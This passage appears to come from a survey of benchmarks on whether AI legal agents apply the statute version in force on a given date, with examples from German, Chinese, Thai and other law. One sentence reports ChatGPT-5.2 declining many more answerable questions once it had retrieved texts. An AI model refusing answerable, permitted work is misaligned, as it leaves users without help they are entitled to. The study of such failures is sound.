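| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | One | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Several | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

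Dated texts gave the best results for every model, but the models still differed. DeepSeek v3.2 got half or more of the outcomes wrong even when the filter had removed every version from the wrong period. ChatGPT-5.2 refused one of the 113 single-provision questions when answering from memory, but 11 or 15 of them when it had retrieved texts, and as many as 20 of the 84 questions that needed several provisions. It may have treated the retrieved provisions as insufficient, so an operator who installs a date filter should also check whether the model now declines questions it could answer.

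Web search slightly reduced ChatGPT-5.2's score for outcomes, even though the model identified the right version more often. Answers based on web search were also less reliable for older events. Prior and colleagues split the questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the period they cover. With web search, average marks for outcomes were 0.20 to 0.24 lower on the older half. With the other methods, the gap was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that the search results caused much of the problem, but it is still unclear how strong the bias is in the models themselves.

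The researchers suspect that search tools favour fresh pages. A model that ranks the results can make this worse. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages about general topics. They gave the newest date to the lowest-ranked passage and the oldest to the highest, then asked seven models to rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten passages moved later by up to 4.8 years. All seven models favoured passages with newer dates, though GPT-4o and other large models changed their rankings less than small ones did. These models are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

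Newer models still make mistakes with web search, at least on general knowledge. Hu and colleagues tested models on questions about fast-changing facts and found that search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6 to 70.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4 to 49.3 percent. To learn why the two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still failed, they reran each failed question with only the documents that contained the answer. If the model then succeeded, they added the other search results back, and if it failed again, they concluded that those results had misled it. This was the most common cause of failure, ahead of not finding the right page.

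Outdated pages about Britain's offence on fake intimate images could mislead an agent in the same way. Telling the agent to trust the newest page would help with a question about the law today, but would be bad advice for a question about the law in December 2025, before the offence began.

Hu and colleagues found that two earlier tests rewarded this shortcut, because nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. A system could do well on such tests and still fail on legal questions about the past. Training is another possible remedy, and *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes agents that learn to search for the law in force on a particular date.

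### Where dated texts come from

A date filter needs a database that contains every version of the law with the correct dates. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany has no such official archive. The government's website shows only current law. The official gazette publishes amendments as instructions to change certain words, and readers have to apply these to the earlier text themselves. The texts used in the test of dated retrieval came from buzer.de, a private website with unofficial versions.

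Even the current consolidated text can lag behind the law. An act on privacy in telecommunications that took effect on 14 May 2024 was still missing from the consolidated text on 30 July 2025. Courts also miss changes in the law. In October 2019 an administrative court in Baden-Württemberg banned evening matches at SC Freiburg's new stadium, relying on noise limits that a new regulation had replaced two years earlier. An agent with a date filter would make the same mistake if its database lacked the new regulation.

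Prior, Hof and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce the missing text by applying amendments to the earlier version. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, produced exactly the right text for 50.3 percent of 908 amended provisions overall and 75.9 percent of those in the Criminal Code. When it had to apply several amendments in sequence, only 20.5 percent of its texts across the four codes were exact. Some failures came from errors in extracting text from the gazette, and a legal expert who reviewed 100 inexact results judged that 78 needed only trivial corrections. But a single wrong number can change a maximum sentence, so the researchers recommend treating such texts as drafts for a person to check.

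A second model used to check answers can miss those based on replaced texts if it is given an incomplete record of replacements. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, not laws. They showed AI judges an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the old and new documents. In some runs they added a record of which documents had replaced which, with half the entries deleted. For the 24 replacements missing from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 errors with the documents alone but only 1 when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9.

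The judges apparently relied on the record more than on the documents they were given. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for both models, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid. An operator whose legal database has gaps should tell the checking model about them, and should not assume that more information will make it more accurate.

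### Newer models and their memory for dates

Newer models have since replaced all five models in the German test, and nobody appears to have repeated the same questions with current ones. The closest substitute is a test of French tax law by Cymbler and colleagues. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for 209 figures that applied on particular dates, such as tax thresholds and allowances. The models averaged 3.0 percent from memory, 2.7 percent when given the current text of the right article, and 98.3 percent when software selected the version by date.

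The two scores are low largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models had answered from memory in four attempts, and they kept only one question whose answer still appeared in the current text. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much French tax law the models know.

The 98.3 percent is more informative because every model, including much weaker ones, scored above 95 percent with dated texts. That score is higher than any in the German test, probably because the French questions ask for a single number and most name the article that contains it. Working out whether a police officer acted lawfully, as in the German test, takes more reasoning. The French test also did not include web search.

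The poor result with current texts matters mainly for agents that judge past acts, because a well-maintained database of current law is enough for deciding what to do today.

A cheaper approach would be to let the model recall when each version of a statute applied. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Chinese statutes and no search tool. Models had to give the date a version took effect, name the version in force on a given day, and say whether a particular version was in force on a given day. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "With thinking" means that the model reasoned before answering.

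| Model | Effective date | Version in force | In force, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 80.6 | 58.6 | 90.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with thinking | 85.8 | 60.6 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking | 85.4 | 57.7 | 90.8 |

Thinking greatly improved the yes-or-no answers, perhaps because it let the models compare the date in the question with the dates they remembered. It helped much less when they had to name the version of the statute, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 60 percent. The models could generally handle dates, and when a court case supplied them, GPT-5.4 put events in order and counted the days between them correctly about 98 percent of the time.

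About 85 percent of the mistakes in naming a version had the right statute but the wrong label, such as a missing or incorrect amendment year. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.4 mostly omitted the label. Under the test's instructions, a title without a label meant the original statute, so these answers in effect cited the oldest text. With thinking turned on, the model omitted fewer labels but invented more.

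These errors are a good reason to take validity windows from a database instead of the model's memory. The test covers Chinese statutes in general, with no separate results for criminal law. It also does not check whether a model can reproduce what each version says, so a model could name the right version of an offence and still give the wrong penalty.

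## Databases that keep every version of a statute: Chinese and Thai tests

Researchers have built two large databases, one of Chinese law and one of Thai law, that store each version of a statute with its dates, and have tested how well models use them. Both contain offences and penalties, which the German and French tests left out.

### Finding the version for a given date

An ordinary online code keeps one text for each provision and overwrites it after an amendment. A versioned database keeps every text as a separate record with its own validity window. A query for date *t* returns a record if

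start ≤ *t* < end

so the version must have started on or before that date and ended after it. The version now in force has no end date, and the software treats a missing end date as later than any other.

The invented offence of selling voice-imitating software would have two records:

| Version | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year maximum | 1 October 2024 | 1 April 2025 |
| Four-year maximum | 1 April 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

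A query for 15 November 2024 returns the first record. A query for 1 April 2025, the day of the amendment, returns only the second. The German test's filter instead used the last day a version was in force as the end date, which would be 31 March here. Either convention works, but a developer who mixes them can get two versions at the changeover, or none.

Queries for August 2024 and June 2026 return nothing, which is correct because selling the software was not a crime on either date. But a query also returns nothing when the database is incomplete or the search terms are wrong, so an agent that reads every empty result as "legal" will sometimes be wrong. A safer design gives the repeal its own record, starting on 1 January 2026, with a note that the offence no longer exists.

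### An agent trained to search Chinese law by date

Fan and colleagues' *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, published in May 2026, opens with a criminal case from 2010. The question is whether the offender can get probation under Article 74 of China's Criminal Law, and the 2009 and 2023 versions of the law give opposite answers. The researchers apply the 2009 version because of non-retroactivity. This is correct if the later rule is harsher, but under lex mitior a milder later rule could apply instead.

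The researchers built a database of 16 major Chinese statutes, including the Criminal Law, with every version of each article. They trained LegalSearch-R1, an agent based on a small 7-billion-parameter model, to use the database alongside web search. They told the agent that its legal knowledge may be out of date and that it must not rely on anything it has not looked up.

When the agent queries the database, a second model extracts any dates, article numbers and legal terms from the query. The software discards every version whose validity window does not overlap those dates. It then ranks the remaining articles in three lists: by exact matches with the legal terms, by similarity of meaning, and by BM25, a standard formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. An article's combined score is

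score = 3/(60 + *r*₁) + 2/(60 + *r*₂) + 1/(60 + *r*₃)

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are its places in the three lists.

In an invented example, an article on probation ranks third for exact matches, first for meaning and second for shared words. It scores 3/63 + 2/61 + 1/62, or about 0.0965. An article on parole ranks first, fifth and twentieth on the same measures, and scores 3/61 + 2/65 + 1/80, or about 0.0924. The probation article ranks higher overall, even though the parole article is first in the most heavily weighted list, because adding 60 to every rank keeps a single first place from deciding the result.

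The formula does not use the date. If the old and new versions of Article 74 both passed the filter and ranked first and second in every list, they would score 0.0984 and 0.0968, and small differences in wording would determine which came first. The filter therefore has to remove the wrong version before the ranking starts.

When a query contains only a year, the software searches from 1 January to 31 December, so it returns both versions of an article that changed during that year. A database of Indian law built this way would return both the old and new penal codes for the query "murder 2024".

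A worked example in the paper suggests the filter may also let through versions from the wrong period. In this civil case about a disputed will, the agent searched for the rules of 2004. Fan and colleagues write that the filter returned the old Inheritance Law rather than the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, but the search results they print contain articles from both laws. The agent still applied the old law because it had noted in its reasoning that the events took place between 2001 and 2004.

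### Learning to put dates in queries

LegalSearch-R1 learned to search by trial and error. It made eight attempts at each training question. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The training software then compared each reward *R* with the other rewards for the same question:

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the choices in attempts with positive values more likely and the choices in the others less likely.

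The reward does not depend directly on whether a query contains a date. The agent presumably learned to include dates because dated queries more often led to the correct answer. The researchers also strengthened the training signal for words the model was unsure about, expecting this to help it learn about dates faster.

In tests on seven legal tasks, LegalSearch-R1 made 502 dated queries. Other search agents, trained on the same data and from the same underlying model, made between 97 and 227. The count shows that the agent learned to date its queries, but not how often it chose the right date.

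Recitation is a better test of that. One question is set in March 2004 and asks for the full text of Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law then in force. The questions cover that law, the Criminal Law and the Civil Procedure Law, in 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. The recitation score measures how closely an answer matches the official wording, with 100 for a perfect match. The figures for the other two tasks in this table are percentages of correct answers.

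| Task | LegalSearch-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | LegalDelta, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting an article as of a given date | 96.7 | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| Naming the criminal charge | 62.5 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| Predicting the prison term | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.3 |

LegalSearch-R1 had a higher recitation score than the models it was compared with, the best of which was DeepSeek-V3.2. But LegalSearch-R1 could copy the text from a database, so its lead mainly shows that it usually found the right version. Models working from memory did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones.

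The researchers also trained an agent with web search but no statute database. It ended training with an average reward of 0.469, compared with 0.561 for the full system. These figures come from the training questions, so they are only weak evidence of how much the database would help with new questions.

On the other six tasks, LegalSearch-R1 had almost no advantage. It averaged 49.1, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, averaged 48.4 without looking anything up. In 128 criminal cases, LegalSearch-R1 named the right charge only two more times than LegalDelta, a model specialised in Chinese law. It did worse at predicting prison terms, where an answer had to match the court's sentence exactly. Judges choose a term within a range, so the text of the statute isn't enough to determine the exact sentence.

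### What the wrong version costs in Thai cases

LegalSearch-R1's results show that an agent can learn to find old law, but they don't show how much harm using the wrong version does. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured this in *NitiBench+*, using Thai court decisions. They first compared the law cited in 156,650 decisions of four courts with the law on 1 September 2026. In 50.7 percent of all the decisions, and 67.1 percent of the Supreme Court's, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared since the ruling. Some of these changes affected only the wording, so the share of cases that would come out differently today is smaller.

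The researchers then turned 1,670 decisions into test cases and gave them to 13 models with public weights. Each model received the facts and the sections the court had relied on, once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with the current text. Three other models graded each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's rules for marking essays, and the median grade was the final score.

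In a second experiment, the models had to find the law themselves, either in an index of current law or in one limited to the law in force on the day of the decision.

| Law the court relied on | Cases | Points lost by reading current text | Points gained by searching the law of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

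Repealed law caused the largest loss because the current code no longer contains the text the model needs. An operator that deletes repealed provisions from its index, perhaps to avoid outdated answers, would create the same problem for an agent that reviews past conduct.

The loss for amended law is an average of two very different groups. Reading the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points in the 428 cases where the amendment had changed the rule the question depended on, but did not lower it in the 331 cases where only the wording had changed.

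The size of an edit was a poor guide to its importance. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to section 115 alone, which removed a protection for good-faith buyers in the situation before the court. This example is civil, but an equally small edit could remove a criminal defence. An agent that compares two versions of an offence should therefore read both in full, even when the change is short.

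Most of the damage was to the models' reasoning. When the models received the old text, the share of answers that matched the court's verdict rose from 53.9 to 58.4 percent with repealed law and from 57.6 to 59.2 percent with amended law. These fairly small differences matter more than the grades if an agent only has to decide whether an old payment was a crime, but the quality of the reasoning also matters if it drafts a report to prosecutors.

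Checking section numbers would have missed nearly all of this, because the models cited the right section but used the wrong year's version of its text. When an amendment had changed the rule, their citations were almost as accurate with the current text as with the old one.

Better models lost more points, with Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, losing 0.45 on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that strong models base their answers more closely on the text they receive, so the wrong version will lower scores more as models improve. This is plausible, but they did not give current text to the leading commercial models, so they have not tested it on those models.

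### Criminal and narcotics cases

Nearly all the criminal cases in the test depend on law that has since changed. Only 13 of the 146 cases on general criminal law cite only unchanged sections. In 106 the most serious change is an amendment, and in 27 it is a repeal. In narcotics law, 3 of 74 cases cite only unchanged sections, and 69 cite at least one that no longer exists. The researchers chose cases partly by whether the law had changed, so these shares do not describe Thai criminal judgments in general.

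The table gives the 13 models' average grades out of 10.

| Setting | All 17 fields of law | Criminal | Narcotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.80 |
| Searching the law in force at the decision | 2.46 | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| Given the court's sections from that day | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.13 |

General criminal law is about as hard for these models as the rest of the test, and narcotics law is somewhat harder. The researchers report the drop in score from using the wrong version of a statute only for all fields combined. If narcotics cases are like the others, the drop there should be close to the 0.79 points for repealed law, but nobody has measured it.

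Current commercial models do far better. On a separate set of 500 cases, with about 30 from each field, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest in criminal law (7.51) and Gemini 4 Carbon in narcotics law (7.60). Claude Fable 5.1 scored best overall, with 7.40 from memory, 7.78 with a search tool and 8.04 when given the right sections. A database with dated versions of the law thus added little to the model's performance from memory on Thai law. But the decisions are public and go back to 1949, so the model may have been trained on some of them. Its training could not have covered a change in the law after its cutoff.

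The benchmark's filter selects the law in force on the day of the decision, which does not always suit criminal cases, because criminal courts start from the law in force on the day of the act. The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix, citing sections 2 and 3 of the Thai Penal Code. If a drug law was repealed between a man's offence and his conviction under it, the filter would discard the statute that the court applied. The researchers say such citations are rare in their data, but they might not be rare in a tool for criminal lawyers, because every repeal leaves some cases pending.

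### Why a search can still fail

Searches found the court's sections only 48 percent of the time even when the index contained the right versions, compared with 40 percent in the index of current law. A search can fail because a user's story and a statute use different words for the same conduct. For example, a user might write "He kept the deposit and stopped answering" without using the word "fraud".

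Another cause is that some models hardly search. OpenThaiGPT 8B never used the tool and gained nothing from the historical index. Muse Glimmer 30B searched about 16 times per case and gained 1.51 points on repealed law. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash searched about 18 times and did as well as when it received the court's sections directly. More searching is not always better, as Gemini 4 Hydrogen searched most but ranked fifth overall. But an operator should at least check the logs to confirm that its agent uses the database.

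Some errors are in the records themselves. The record for India's dormant hit-and-run clause should have a blank start date, which the software treats as "not yet in force". If a developer enters the rest of the code's start date instead, the filter will select the clause for every date since July 2024.

A database of statutes also omits court rulings that strike down or narrow offences. LegalSearch-R1's collection contains no court decisions, which Fan and colleagues explain by the central role of codes in Chinese law. Such a collection would still return an offence that a court had struck down, as happened with adultery in India. To prevent this, the developer could add the date of the ruling to the provision's record and have the filter treat it like a repeal date. This would not work for a ruling that only narrows an offence, such as the Indian decision on genuine promises of marriage,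 because the offence remains in force. The agent has to read such a ruling along with the statute.

### How current the official databases are

A developer who wants a versioned database of criminal law would normally start with the government's own texts. Of the three countries compared here, Britain has the most complete history of these texts. Its official legislation website has dated versions of most statutes, generally going back to February 1991.

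The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* state that all Acts on the website are kept up to date, but with a delay. The editors aim to add each amendment within three months of its taking effect, and usually do so much sooner. New Acts appear separately, normally within 24 hours of their publication in print. An agent that checks only the updated text of an older Act could therefore miss a new offence, even though the Act that created it is on the same website. For example, the offence of making a fake intimate image was added to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 on 6 February 2026, and the three-month target would have allowed the editors until early May to update the text.

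Warnings on the website help cover the gap. The notice on the *Perjury Act 1911*, for example, states that the text includes all changes known to be in force by 10 August 2026, and that others may follow. An agent that reads it in October therefore knows to check the last two months of legislation. But the editors typically need four to eight weeks to list the effects of a new Act, so for a short time a page may lack both the amendment and the warning.

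A search by date can omit the warning that the editors have not yet made some changes. The version of the *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981* (2016) for 10 August 2016 correctly shows that a new version replaced it on 3 February 2017. According to a note, however, changes the editors have not yet made appear only in the latest or prospective version. An agent that requests the law for a particular day should therefore also open the latest version to check for them.

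The website has other limits that matter for criminal law:

- **Place:** Two versions of a section can be in force on the same day in different parts of the United Kingdom, so a query needs a place as well as a date.
- **Changes outside the text:** One law can extend or restrict another without altering its wording. The editors record this in notes, which a program that copies only the text would lose.
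- **Revoked regulations:** The website may have no historical versions of regulations that ministers made before 2018 and later revoked in full. An agent might need one of these to judge an old breach.
- **Court rulings:** The website contains no case law.

The website also has an undated page, *Limitations*, which warns developers that the text available to their programs is "somewhat out of date". This warning refers to an older database and is inconsistent with the current help page. An agent that found only the warning might reject a source that is now well maintained.

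The United States publishes its federal laws as a single code. According to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *About the United States Code and This Website*, the office updates the online text throughout each session of Congress, while the printed edition lags behind. Readers can search yearly versions back to 1994 and download "release points", snapshots of the code after particular laws, back to 2013.

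The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Prior Release Points* lists four successive snapshots of the U.S. Code from the winter of 2025 to 2026 that left out Public Law 119-60 but included laws with higher numbers. One of the four updated title 18, which contains most federal crimes, and title 18 changed again when the office added the missing law. A program that recorded only the highest law number on each snapshot's label would have treated an incomplete criminal code as complete.

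Watching title 18 alone is not enough either. The snapshot for 19 May 2025, the day the President signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, lists changes to titles 2 and 47 but none to title 18, because the new offences are part of communications law. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *United States Code Classification Tables* are more reliable because an agent can use them to check whether Congress has recently amended a section in any title.

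Snapshots also differ from validity windows because they show which laws the office had added to the code by a certain point, not when a provision applied. A snapshot from June 2025 could include the duty to remove intimate images even though platforms had another eleven months to comply. A developer who used the snapshot's date as the start date would record the duty as beginning too early.

The entries for Germany in this table come from the research by Prior, Hof and colleagues, not from the government.

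| | United Kingdom | United States (federal) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official historical versions | By exact date, mostly since 1991 | By year since 1994, and in snapshots since 2013 | None |
| Delay in updating | Target of at most three months | Continuous updates, but some laws wait for a later snapshot | More than a year in one known case |

Delays in updating the official text matter most to an agent deciding whether to act today. It could start with that text and then search the newest Acts and commencement orders for anything that affects the offence. An agent judging conduct from 2015 can largely ignore the delays, but it needs an archive of past versions, which Germany does not officially provide.

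### A query for the mildest law

A filter set to a single date cannot apply lex mitior, but a query that covers a period can supply the versions to compare. In the voice-software example, the trader sold a copy in November 2024 and the case ends in June 2026. If *a* is the date of the act and *j* the date of the final judgment, the query should return every record for which

start ≤ *j* and end > *a*

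This selects each version that was in force at any time between the two dates.

| Query | Records returned |
|---|---|
| Date of the act | Two-year maximum |
| Date of the judgment | Repeal |
| Whole period | Two-year maximum, four-year maximum, repeal |

The act-date filter would lead an agent to report a possible two-year sentence, although under lex mitior the trader should go free. The judgment-date filter happens to find the mildest law here, but it would miss it if parliament had brought the offence back before the trial, as Oregon did with drug possession. Only the query for the whole period works in both cases.

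The query can find the mildest law only if the database has a separate record of the repeal. Without that record, the query returns two texts, with maximum sentences of two and four years, and an agent that picks the milder one still sends the trader to prison, even though the trader's conduct is no longer an offence.

The database also has to link each old offence to its successor, or to several successors if the legislature has split it. Without these links, a search for later versions of India's old murder section would find the offence of religious insult, which now has that section number. Temporary laws should be marked too, so that the agent does not treat their expiry as leniency.

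The query only collects candidate versions. The agent still has to check whether the country's courts make this comparison and whether each version could have applied to the defendant.

The Thai test cannot show whether models would do this well, because its filter uses one fixed date for each case. LegalSearch-R1's filter accepts a period, which is how it returns two versions for a bare year. If the agent entered the dates of an act and a judgment, the filter would return every version between them. But the agent's training questions give it at most one date and treat one version as correct, so it has had no reason to learn to enter two.

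## China's Civil Code and the tendency to apply the newer law

The German test did not show how much of the preference for newer law comes from search results and how much from the models themselves. Huang and colleagues' *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* tests models without a search tool or database, using real Chinese court cases. All the cases are civil, such as disputes over contracts, property and inheritance, so they show only by analogy how a model would handle a criminal charge.

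China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced several statutes, including the Contract Law, the Property Law and the Succession Law. It kept much of their content, so many disputes have an old provision and a very similar new one. The date of the events usually determines which applies.

### How Chinese courts choose between old and new

The rules for this choice are in the Supreme People's Court's *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2020), which a journal of Chinese law reprinted with a German translation. By default, the old statutes govern events before 2021 and the Code governs later ones. A single contract can fall under both. If a company signed a five-year lease in 2019, the old law governs a dispute over 2020 rent, and the Code governs a dispute over 2022 rent.

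There are many exceptions. Courts may apply the Code to earlier events if doing so better protects people's lawful rights, the social and economic order or "core socialist values". They may also use it to fill a gap in the old law, unless that would clearly reduce a party's rights, add to their duties or upset their reasonable expectations. For example, the old Succession Law did not let a nephew inherit in place of a parent who had died, but the Code does. If his aunt died in 2019 and left no other heir, he can claim under the Code, provided her estate is still unsettled.

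### The cases and the score

The October 2026 version of the benchmark draws on 51,956 judgments from China's official online collection (an earlier version used 26,000). The courts applied the earlier statutes in half of these judgments and the Code in the other half. Each model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to list the provisions that should apply. The researchers compared its answer with the law the court had cited.

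Each run used 100 randomly chosen cases from each half rather than every judgment. The main results average four runs, so they cover at most 800 judgments. That is enough to detect large differences, since the standard errors (a measure of how much the averages would vary with other samples) were all below 0.03.

The score for a case is

score = statutes the model cited in the right version / statutes that the court, the model or both cited

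An old statute and the part of the Code that replaced it count as two versions of the same statute. For example, a court might apply the old Contract Law and the old Property Law to a dispute over a 2018 loan secured on a house, while a model cites the old Contract Law, the Code's property book and the Code's book on civil wrongs. The court and the model cite three statutes between them, and the model has the right version of one, so it scores 1/3. If it had cited the Code for both contract and property, it would have scored 0. A model that cites both versions of a statute gets no credit for that statute.

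The court's citations are an imperfect answer key for the old-law cases. A judge who ruled before 2021 could not apply the Civil Code, but a judge hearing the same dispute today might apply it under one of the exceptions. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible, but the exceptions are too limited to explain the results.

### Results

The table shows each model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, at its highest reasoning setting. The last column shows the share of the model's errors, over both halves, that came from citing the Code where the court had applied an older statute. When a case required several statutes, each missed statute counted as a fraction of an error.

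| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases | Errors that applied new law to old cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.148 | 0.730 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 | 79% |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.093 | 0.800 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.092 | 0.746 | 85% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.080 | 0.787 | 89% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.028 | 0.798 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.020 | 0.765 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 | 89% |

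All nine models scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law ones. The new-law scores show that the models could usually find the right area of law. If they had done that equally well in the old-law cases and chosen between the old and new versions at random, they would have scored about 0.35 to 0.42. Every model did worse than that, including LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, so the models had a strong bias toward the Code and were not just uncertain about dates.

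The opposite mistake, applying an old statute where the Code governed, made up at most 14 percent of any model's errors. The share in the last column is slightly inflated because it includes answers that cited both versions in old-law cases, but such answers cannot explain scores close to zero.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between old-law and new-law scores but not closed it. The best old-law score among the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models was 0.410, from GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323, far above Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.124 without reasoning to 0.410 at medium effort on old-law cases, but fell from 0.788 to 0.682 on new-law cases. Its average across the two halves rose from 0.456 to 0.546, so it became better at telling the cases apart as well as more likely to cite old law.

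### Models that knew the rules

A model could fail these cases because it had never learned the old statutes, or because it failed to identify when they still apply. The researchers tested both explanations. They first showed the models 50 provisions, half from the Code and half from older statutes, and asked which of two statutes each came from. The models answered between 88 and 100 percent correctly. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers asked models to recite the old provisions they had failed to cite, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so almost perfectly.

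They then asked 16 questions about the Supreme People's Court's rules, such as which law governs a contract signed before 2021 if the dispute is about performance from 2021 onward. Every model got more than 80 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 16 correctly, yet almost never applied the old law in the actual cases.

These questions were easier than the cases in one important respect, because the model was told that timing mattered and had only two answers to choose from. In a real judgment, the model has to find the relevant date in a long account of a dispute and recognise without prompting that an older statute might apply. The results therefore rule out ignorance of non-retroactivity, but the model could still fail to consider which law applies. An operator who tests a legal agent with questions about this principle could get excellent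 answers from a model that ignores it in its work.

Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 improved steadily on old-law cases, from 0.021 with no reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 at every setting. Qwen3-30B scored 0.292 in its ordinary version but only 0.020 in its "thinking" version.

The study's later figures do not support the earlier version's conclusion that models with stronger general reasoning tend to do worse at this task. The researchers compared old-law scores with results on three tests of science, academic knowledge and programming. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so general ability was almost unrelated to the choice of version, and the slight relationship was positive. Only ten to thirteen model settings had the necessary scores, too few to establish a weak relationship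 either way.

### Reminders to check dates

If models have learned the rules but fail to apply them, a reminder in the operator's instructions might help. The researchers tested a weak reminder and a strong one. The weak one told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, without stating any rule. The strong one added that civil law is normally not retroactive and that the facts might require the old law, and it summarised the exceptions. The table gives scores on old-law cases.

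| Model and setting | No reminder | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.237 | 0.416 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 0.135 | 0.474 | 0.486 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-80B, ordinary | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
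| Qwen3-30B, ordinary | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

For most models that reasoned before answering, the weak reminder produced most of the improvement. This fits with their already having the knowledge and needing only a reminder to use it. The ordinary versions of the two smaller Qwen models gained nothing, perhaps because they answered immediately, without working through the dates. Claude Opus 4.6 did reason, but it still applied the Code to most old cases even when the strong reminder stated the rule.

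The best score in the table, 0.512, is well below the same model's score on new-law cases. The researchers tested the reminders only on old-law cases, so a reminder that made a model cite old statutes indiscriminately would have looked like a success. An operator who adds a reminder should therefore check that the model still applies new law to recent events.

### What the uncertainty measurement can show

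Huang and colleagues suspect that training causes the bias. Developers teach models to reason by rewarding correct answers, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and this can make a model settle on one line of reasoning and stop exploring others. Recent texts discuss the Code far more than the statutes it replaced, so the researchers suggest that models came to apply the Code by habit.

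To look for signs of this, they measured how uncertain four models with public weights were about their next word when their reasoning mentioned a law's name or its period of validity. The measure is *entropy*,

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible next word. If a model gives "Civil Code" a probability of 0.99 and "Contract Law" 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is about 0.61, and the model will follow the second path much more often.

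Entropy rose with the reminders in all four models. In the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, it rose from 0.315 with no reminder to 0.462 with the strong reminder, while the old-law score rose from 0.020 to 0.450. But more uncertainty did not always bring more accuracy. In Qwen3-235B, entropy was slightly higher with the strong reminder than with the weak one, but the score was the same.

The measurement does not establish that training caused the bias. The researchers did not compare a model before and after that kind of training, or change the training to see whether the bias disappeared. The reminders also changed the models' reasoning, and a model that discusses two statutes will be less certain which name comes next. The greater uncertainty may therefore be a result of considering the old law rather than its cause.

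The way the researchers ran the models also affected the scores. With the weak reminder and the same prompts and settings, Qwen3-235B scored 0.330 through an online service and 0.524 on the researchers' own computers, where they ran it for the entropy test. Small differences between models in the other tables therefore deserve little weight.

### Korean questions that include crimes

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests a related skill on Korean law, including some criminal cases. In 100 of its questions, a model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of a later change in the law. It must choose which of four combinations of act date and trial date would lead a court to the same result, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

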